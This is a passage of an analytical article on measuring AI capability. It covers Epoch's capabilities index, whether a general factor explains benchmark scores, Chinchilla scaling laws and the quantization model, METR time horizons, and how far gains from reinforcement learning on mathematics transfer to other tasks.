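All four are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before they answer. Since the first of them appeared, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. In September 2026 Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. That record may soon be beaten, since OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

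The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so the index barely separates them. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly five points, and the intervals in the table are three to five points wide. The index clearly shows that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but it is much less reliable for identifying the best of several current rivals.

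Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares two models from September 2026, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, on nine tests. Astra leads on five, including scientific programming by 12 percentage points and office automation by 10. Fable leads on the other four, including a broad exam of expert questions by 8 points. As on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the ranking depends on how much each test counts.

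Artificial Analysis, which runs a competing index, changed its tests twice in the week after Astra came out. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable led 66 to 61 at first. Artificial Analysis then added new tests and dropped one that had saturated, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days later it added two more tests, and the scores tied at 53.

Epoch's index adjusts for the difficulty of new tests, which should reduce such jumps, but it still depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would double its weight. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times, the yearly rise nearly always stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. So the choice of tests matters little for the trend over several years, but it can easily determine which of two models a few points apart ranks higher.

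### How much the single number captures

The method assumes that one ability is enough to describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is false. The number's value as a summary depends on how well it predicts benchmark scores. When they hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, the predictions accounted for 86 per cent of the variance and were typically off by about ten percentage points. Much of that accuracy comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks rather than differences between models. Within individual benchmarks that have more than 25 scores, the fitted curves account for 71 per cent of the variance on average.

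METR's time horizons are a stricter check because they were not an input to the calculation. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60 per cent of METR's models and tested it on the others. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, while the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62 per cent. Both measures rise with release date, so part of the agreement only reflects newer models being better. Even so, the combined number predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, as expected if the benchmarks measure something in common.

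Developers might have raised their models' scores on the index by training for well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which AI companies had reported their own results with other benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about eleven weeks of progress at the usual rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

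Epoch AI has also correlated the benchmarks directly, using the models' ranks instead of their scores. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower. However, some pairs of tests have only five models in common, and models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch's newsletter and the main text of its web page give the same results, but the page's methods note swaps two of them. The main text also gives the number of benchmarks as 17, while the note and the newsletter give it as 15.

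Estimates of the general factor's share of the variance differ a good deal. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the data behind the index explains about half the variance, much as in human test batteries, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76.

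The two results need not conflict. Epoch used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and its tests include video, games and computer use. A narrower range of models and a wider range of tasks both weaken correlations. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models. That can inflate correlations, because it assumes that models that perform alike on some tests perform alike on others.

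### Claude models and the two worlds

Epoch's second component is small, only just larger than one would expect from random data. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by doing office tasks or operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models from Anthropic, while the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

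Ho and colleagues see a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its ability implies on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models do better. Models from one company share data and methods, so the results from five Claude models are far from independent, but the pattern fits what Anthropic is known to work on.

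Epoch AI contrasts two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. Some of AI's history looks contingent. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Other parts look deep, as when models trained only to predict web text began to beat specialized programs on many language tasks.

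The contingent world can produce a general factor as strong as any in these data. Suppose a model's score on each ability is its developer's total effort plus the extra attention that ability gets. If the first has a variance of 3 across models and the second a variance of 1, any two abilities correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. This is Thomson's point about the dice, with company budgets in place of shared elements. We therefore can't tell which world we are in from the size of the factor.

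Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch thinks the large sums developers spend on specialized training data are stronger evidence, although developers might spend that money even if training on one task helped with many others. In a contingent world, progress can still be broad, but someone has to pay for each improvement, and progress would slow if investment did.

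One test Epoch proposes is whether scores on a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this on ten models, using three tests from clinical psychology. The models had to complete a pattern of shapes or symbols, search boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their average score on the three tests correlates at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. But the pattern test correlates at only 0.09 when the patterns are images.

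That low figure is weak evidence against a common ability. Even with all ten models, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.68. A model may also fail because it misreads the picture. In one version of the box task, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the images that gave no new information. The tests are also not entirely unfamiliar, since all three are classics of psychology and the models' training data surely includes descriptions of them.

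### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and then weakened as reasoning models arrived and began to specialize. He collected published results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with 58 per cent of the scores missing. His main comparison uses four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

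| Models released | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. With so few models, the first component would be large even if the four tests were unrelated. The squared correlation between two unrelated sets of n scores averages 1/(n − 1), which is one third for four models. The squares of the components' shares of the variance then add up to 0.5 on average, and the largest share can't be smaller than that sum. Unrelated tests would therefore give a first component of at least 50 per cent on average, which is not far below 64 per cent.

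The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is based on slightly larger groups, but it may have a simpler cause. By 2024 the leading models were approaching the maximum score on several of these tests. Once every model scores above 90 per cent, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities have not changed. The logistic curve in Epoch's index allows for this effect, unlike principal components of raw scores.

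Krakauer's other calculations show a factor that hardly changes. In one, he added models in order of release and recomputed the components each time. The first component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance, peaking at 95.5 per cent in early 2024 and ending at 93.3. This method has the opposite weakness, because the old, weak models remain in the sample and their contrast with the new ones keeps the correlations high whatever the new models are like.

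A fairer test removes the effect of release date, as Spearman removed the effect of his pupils' ages. Krakauer did this for the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the same four plus a test of graduate-level science. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in the scores. After he removed it, all ten correlations were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90 to 77 per cent. A model that scores higher than expected for its release date on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on the others, so the factor reflects more than progress over time.

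He also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialization hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. When a component weights K tests almost equally, what is left of the K scores must add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above zero on some tests has to be below it on others. The average correlation then comes out close to

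$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's average is almost exactly what the arithmetic requires.

The grouping of the tests is more informative. Competition mathematics groups with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, both before and after Krakauer removes the effect of time. The two groups may reflect different kinds of ability, hard reasoning and routine execution, or they may only reflect difficulty, since tests that reach their ceiling at the same time tend to correlate. Sha and Zhao's much larger sample, in which effective dimensionality rises again among the strongest open models, supports Krakauer's general idea better than his own four reasoning models do.

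### Profiles instead of a single score

Epoch supplements its general index with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all in the same units. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, and correspondingly less well in other areas.

Other researchers start from a list of abilities. In a proposal that Krakauer discusses, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it, they score a system on each of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in 2026.

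Such a profile can reveal a weakness that every model shares, which a factor analysis misses because it uses only differences between models. If no model could remember last week's conversation, a comparison with an adult human would show the gap. Adding the ten scores together removes this advantage. With equal weights, a system that scores 90 on everything gets the same total as one that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory.

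ADELE ("annotated demand levels"), a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead rates how much each task demands of each of a set of abilities. A model's level on an ability is the demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Supporters of ADELE object to factor analysis because the factors depend on which models and tests are in the sample. Epoch's second component, for example, exists because the sample contains many Claude models, and it might vanish without them. A model's level on a demand scale stays the same whichever other models are tested.

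This objection is sound, but somebody has to choose the abilities in a profile, and a list that works for people may divide a model's abilities wrongly. The four broad human abilities that Ilić and Gignac tried, for example, did not fit language models. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that, for eight of their ten models, the versions of the tests that were hard for people tended only weakly or not at all to be hard for the model.

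Strong correlations might also seem to make a profile pointless, because the scores would differ from one another mostly by chance. How far this is true depends on the accuracy of the tests. For two tests that are equally reliable, the share of the variance in their difference that is not measurement error is

$$\frac{\text{reliability} - \text{correlation}}{1 - \text{correlation}}$$

In Ilić and Gignac's data, a typical benchmark has a reliability of 0.97 and two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, which gives the difference between their scores a reliability of 0.89. For people, with a test reliability of about 0.78 and a correlation of about 0.48, the reliability of the difference is only 0.58. So although the general factor is stronger in language models, a gap between a model's mathematics and reading scores is much less likely to be a chance result of the questions asked than the same gap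 in a child's scores.

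## Scaling laws and whether more compute improves every ability alike

Epoch's index shows how fast the best models have improved, but not how much a given increase in computing power improves them. Developers estimate that with scaling laws, formulas they fit to many training runs of different sizes. These formulas predict loss, not benchmark scores or intelligence. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on.

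Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss on that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 4.6. A model's loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens.

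### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to plan a larger model called Chinchilla, and the formula they fitted now goes by that name:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text increases. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of text to its exposure time. Increasing either one brings out finer detail.

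Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a graph in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants were wrong because of rounding and a fitting program that stopped too early. Their new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

These values imply that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's team did for Chinchilla itself. The original constants implied about 70. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected formula gives:

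| Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 14.2% |

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row takes about 100 times as much compute as the one above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. With unlimited compute, the typical probability would be only 16.2 per cent.

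The last row goes well beyond the size of the models used to fit the formula. With the original constants, the loss at 1 billion parameters is also 2.53, but at 100 billion it is 1.90, which differs from the last row by 0.06. That is a third of the improvement from the second hundredfold increase, so two curves that match for small models can differ noticeably for large ones. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. The advice to increase parameters and text together has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it. The formula itself may be replaced, since a revised version in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds on one set of training runs.

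### Lower loss and higher intelligence

If intelligence grows with the log of resources, as Altman claims, every hundredfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But if we measured intelligence by how far the loss has fallen, the second hundredfold increase would add less than half as much as the first, and intelligence would approach a ceiling.

The steps are equal on a different scale. In the three rows, the loss exceeds its floor of 1.82 by 0.71, 0.31 and 0.14, so each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the excess to 44 per cent of its previous value. The negative natural logarithm of the excess therefore rises by 0.82 each time. The same training runs give a flattening curve on one scale and a straight line on the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either as a scale of intelligence.

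In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak and a strong version of the idea that cognitive ability scales with compute. In the weak version, error falls as a power law, as in the Chinchilla formula. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities also emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute only the weak version, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Altman's claim requires a measure of ability other than error, and neither version provides one.

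### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change on a small share of the text can barely affect it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learns to do arithmetic perfectly and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.005.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that this is how all progress works. In their theory a model learns separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and each of them is either learned or not. Models learn the most often needed quanta first. The share of tokens that need the k-th quantum falls according to a power law:

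$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest case every token depends on exactly one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Each new quantum a model learns lowers its loss slightly, and thousands of these small drops look like a smooth curve. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many. With α at 0.35, close to the Chinchilla value, the larger model would have 45 per cent of the smaller model's removable loss.

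Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits contained an odd or an even number of ones. Small neural networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, starting with the common ones, but their average loss followed a power law.

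The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and found that the loss on most tokens fell gradually as model size increased. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. This makes the theory hard to refute, since both gradual and sudden improvement fit it. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into clusters that seemed to use the same parts of the network. In one cluster, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. Cluster size fell with rank at an exponent of −1.24, and the theory predicted −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But that prediction comes from a loss curve with no floor. Subtracting a floor, as the Chinchilla formula does, would give an exponent of about −1.35, which fits just as well.

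The Chinchilla constants test the theory more strictly. If the exponent for parameters is α, the theory predicts an exponent of α/(α + 1) for text. With the corrected constants, the prediction is 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The original constants gave a much closer match, with 0.25 predicted and 0.28 measured, so the correction counts against this part of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quantization model can predict the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The quantization model's account of how models learn quanta from text is probably wrong, even if separate skills can add up to a power law.

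Michaud and colleagues liken quanta to the mindless agents in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Thomson's sampling model, which they don't discuss, is more similar, since it also builds scores out of many separate elements. In Thomson's model, though, two people with the same total can have different strengths. In the quantization model, a large model has learned every quantum a small one has, and more, so it is never worse at any task. The number of quanta learned, n, would rank all models on every task, so the summary claim would be true. But the claims about cause and transfer would both be false, because no general ability would produce the scores and learning one quantum would not help with the next.

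Performance would still improve at different times on different tasks. On a task that needs only quanta 5,001 to 6,000, it would stay at zero until a model had learned the first 5,000, then rise to perfect while the model grew by a fifth. On a task that draws on the whole sequence, it would improve throughout. Real models do rank differently from task to task. The theory can allow for that if developers train on different mixtures of text, because each mixture puts the quanta in a different order.

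### Single tasks: fast, slow and backwards

Kearns fitted a separate curve of score against model size for each of his 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and the curves differ in steepness and in where they start to rise. Size accounts for 52 per cent of the variance in scores on a task of spotting the funny misspelling of a name, such as "whitesnape" for the band Whitesnake. It accounts for only 12 per cent on "web of lies", in which each person in a chain says whether the previous one lies, and the model must work out whether the last one tells the truth. The models came from many developers with different training methods, which loosens the fit of every curve, but the same models took both tests.

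Scores on some tasks are also harder to extrapolate than scores on others. When Kearns predicted the top scores on each task from size alone, the average squared error was 0.7 on judgements about causes and 25.3 on a puzzle about a person's daily schedule. The typical error on the puzzle was as large as the difference between 63 and 99 per cent correct, although he measured error on a transformed scale that exaggerates differences near 100 per cent.

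Some abilities seem to appear abruptly. On a test of modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), small models failed, and accuracy began to rise only after about 10²² operations of training compute. The scoring rule can create such a jump. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 95 per cent. The share of fully correct answers then rises from 11 to 60 per cent, which is a real jump for anyone who needs the whole answer. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps come from the scoring rule in this way.

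Larger models did worse on a few tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected eleven of them. In one, the model had to give a famous saying an unfamiliar ending, and larger models more often gave the ending they had memorised. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, it fell and then rose. A decline over one range of model sizes therefore does not reliably predict what happens in the next, but these tasks do contradict the idea that every ability improves whenever the loss falls.

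### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares a broader range of tasks. On software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had 50 per cent time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. When models operated a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

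A gap between two abilities persists when both improve at the same rate. If two horizons both double every four months and one is 50 times longer, it stays 50 times longer, and the shorter one remains almost two years behind. Different rates can widen the gap quickly. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

These figures are rough. For several benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks. One of these benchmarks was OSWorld, a test of computer use. Its creators traced 75 per cent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so some of the gap may come from poor tools. On questions about videos, the length of the video hardly affected success, so METR did not calculate a horizon.

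The comparison is also old, since it describes models from early 2025, although *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still cites the gap of 40 to 100 times. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has newer results on software but still relies on the 2025 study for other domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At the long end, Epoch AI gives the example of models quickly finding information in texts that would take most people days to read.

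### The case for even growth

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits. A loss of 2.53 equals 3.65 bits per token. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' bits per character with their average benchmark scores, and the points fell close to a straight line. On single benchmarks, bits per character correlated at −0.95 with scores on trivia questions, −0.89 with MMLU, a broad exam, and −0.88 with a test of everyday situations. The correlations are negative because better models need fewer bits. For MMLU, the correlation strengthened to −0.93 when the models compressed textbooks instead of web pages.

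So a model's loss does predict much of what it can do. The paper calls the relation a universal principle, which is too strong, since anything that improves with scale will correlate with benchmark scores across a mixture of weak and strong models. A straight-line relation is also hard to reconcile with Altman's logarithm. If benchmark scores rise in proportion to the fall in loss, each hundredfold increase in compute adds fewer points than the last, whereas under a logarithm each would add the same number.

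*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested the relation between compression and ability in programming, which earlier work had treated as just another kind of language, and found a logarithmic curve instead of a line. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) raises a philosophical objection by comparing shorthand with a compact description of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. Both save space, but only the description makes the planets easier to understand, so we can't tell what a system has understood from how much it compresses.

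The broadest evidence for even growth comes from work tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers rate the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 tasks from an official American list of job tasks. The workers judged 60 per cent of the answers good enough to use without changes. The share ranged from 50 per cent for legal work to 69 per cent for the written part of installation, maintenance and repair. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the leading models rose from 60 to over 70 per cent on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and improved about as much on shorter and longer ones.

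The task selection favours the models, because GPT-4 had first screened out tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save less than 10 per cent of the time. Even so, the tasks are far more varied than those in any mathematics or code benchmark. But the even progress came from newer models, not simply from larger ones. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. The results are therefore better evidence that models improve broadly over time than that adding parameters raises all abilities together.

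The results also show that a ratio of time horizons can be misleading. In this study, making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Because the curve is so flat, raising the success rate from 60 to 70 per cent is equivalent to handling tasks about 40 times longer at the old rate. METR considers a horizon meaningful only if each doubling of task length raises the odds of failure by at least 28 per cent, but on these tasks the increase was about 8 per cent. A fiftyfold gap between horizons can therefore reflect a huge or a modest difference in success rates, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

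### Reinforcement learning and longer inference

The Chinchilla formula covers only training on text. Since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, developers have also used large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Users can also use more compute by letting a model work through more steps before it answers. The formula has no term for either, so two models with the same number of parameters and the same training text can now differ greatly in ability. A single model's score also depends on how much inference the tester allows, so the tester needs to report that amount. METR gave models enough inference on its software tasks that more no longer helped.

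Reinforcement learning also gives developers more control over which abilities improve. Training on text gives a model some practice in everything people write about, in proportion to how often they write about it. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so developers can use it most easily where a computer can check the answer. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Jason Wei's "verifier's rule", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A program can test code in seconds, but it may take years to judge a legal strategy. METR warns that benchmarks probably overstate how well models do real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks usually cost little to run and mark, which makes it easy for developers to raise scores through reinforcement learning.

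The ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues are some evidence that the gains extend beyond tasks that a program can grade. Workers judged open-ended writing and analysis, and the 2025 models did better than those from 2023 and 2024. But the 2025 models also had better training text and other improvements, so only a transfer experiment could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

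## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and how far the gains spread

Researchers have run transfer experiments mostly with mathematics, because problems are plentiful and a program can check the answers. In a typical study, they train a model on mathematics alone, then test it on programming, science, law or ordinary conversation. The design resembles brain-training trials in people, except that researchers can compare the trained model with an exact copy saved before training. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly across models, which alone might suggest that a model that improves at mathematics will improve at nearly everything.

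### Two ways to train on mathematics

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect worked solutions, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to predict them token by token, as in its original training on text. The model learns the wording and layout of the solutions along with the mathematics.

Reinforcement learning needs only the final answers. In a widely used form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each round has four steps:

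1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. A program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive result more likely, and the tokens in solutions with a negative result less likely.

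If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a reward of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, or none is, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* that training with these rewards raises the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The model learns from text it wrote itself, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate text it might never have produced.

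### The same problems with both methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities more consistently than those trained by fine-tuning. The models differed in many other ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

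They trained copies of it on 47,000 mathematics examples. For fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. One copy learned from long solutions, written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, and another from solutions written without it. A third copy learned by reinforcement learning. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned, thinking | Fine-tuned, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
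|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The second row averages the scores on four tests of science, programming, planning and medical knowledge. The paper gives the average for reinforcement learning as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0. The third row covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Fine-tuning badly damaged these abilities. For example, the score for following instructions fell from 69 to 42 per cent in the copy trained on long solutions, but was 70 per cent after reinforcement learning.

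The gains in the second row need more caution. On the planning test, the base model scored 11 per cent and all three trained copies scored between 65 and 69. Such a large jump after such different kinds of training suggests that the base model often failed to give its answer in the required form. This one test also dominates the index that Huan and colleagues use to summarize transfer:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

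A relative gain is the change divided by the base model's score, so a test with a very low starting score has a large effect on the index. For reinforcement learning, the index is about 80 per cent on the other reasoning tests, but it would be about 15 per cent without the planning test. Scores still rose from 43 to 58 per cent on graduate-level science and from 30 to 41 per cent on programming.

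Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. They measured how far each copy's token probabilities had moved from the base model's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. On instruction-following tasks, the divergence was 0.283 for the copy fine-tuned without thinking and 0.019 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. When they asked for a resignation email, a fine-tuned model chose 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the reinforcement-learning model. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution.

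However, their measure of change in the models' internal activations fits this explanation poorly. On the non-reasoning tasks, the copy fine-tuned on long solutions had shifted only slightly more than the reinforcement-learning copy (38.2 against 36.9) but scored 32 points lower. The other fine-tuned copy had shifted three times as far, yet it scored higher than the copy fine-tuned on long solutions. The kind of change therefore seems to matter more than its size.

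Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, which splits reasoning into five skills, including calculation, recalling facts and checking for errors. Reinforcement learning kept the five in balance, while fine-tuning raised one or two and often pushed others below the base model's level. Both methods changed a similar proportion of the parameters. With either method, gains in mathematics transferred little to non-reasoning tasks. The study follows Huan's models and shares an author with that paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

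### Gains in code but not in law or medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Across 16 benchmarks, the average score rose by 2.9 percentage points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other areas. Results varied widely outside the training areas, where three models lost more than 20 points and one gained 24. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the areas they had trained on, which suggests that something other than transfer, perhaps the test prompts, affected many of the scores.

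For example, Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, scored 1.3 per cent on a set of medical questions, and the model it came from scored 3.3 per cent. The answer to each question is yes, no or maybe, so guessing would get about a third of them right. Both models must usually have failed to answer in the expected form, so the difference between their scores is weak evidence about medical reasoning.

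In a cleaner experiment of its own, the team trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere. It improved at code but got worse on a group of benchmarks covering law, finance, medicine and facts in tables. The code copy also got worse on that group.

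Hu and colleagues attribute this to shared structure. Mathematics and code both require a fixed sequence of logical steps, whereas a legal question may involve weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. The third copy fits this explanation less well. After training on questions from other subjects, it improved at mathematics, held steady at code and got worse on the benchmarks closest to its training. They suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains everything that mathematics requires. But the third copy got worse at loosely structured reasoning, so mastering it can hardly explain the improvement in mathematics. The base model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and perhaps almost any reinforcement learning would have helped it use what it had learned.

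Hu and colleagues also repeated the mathematics experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. Both gains were statistically significant. They count this as another failure to generalize because the two gains again differed by about five points. But the transfer claim is about whether other abilities improve, and here they did, by about a fifth as much as mathematics.

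### Logic puzzles and the limits of mathematical training

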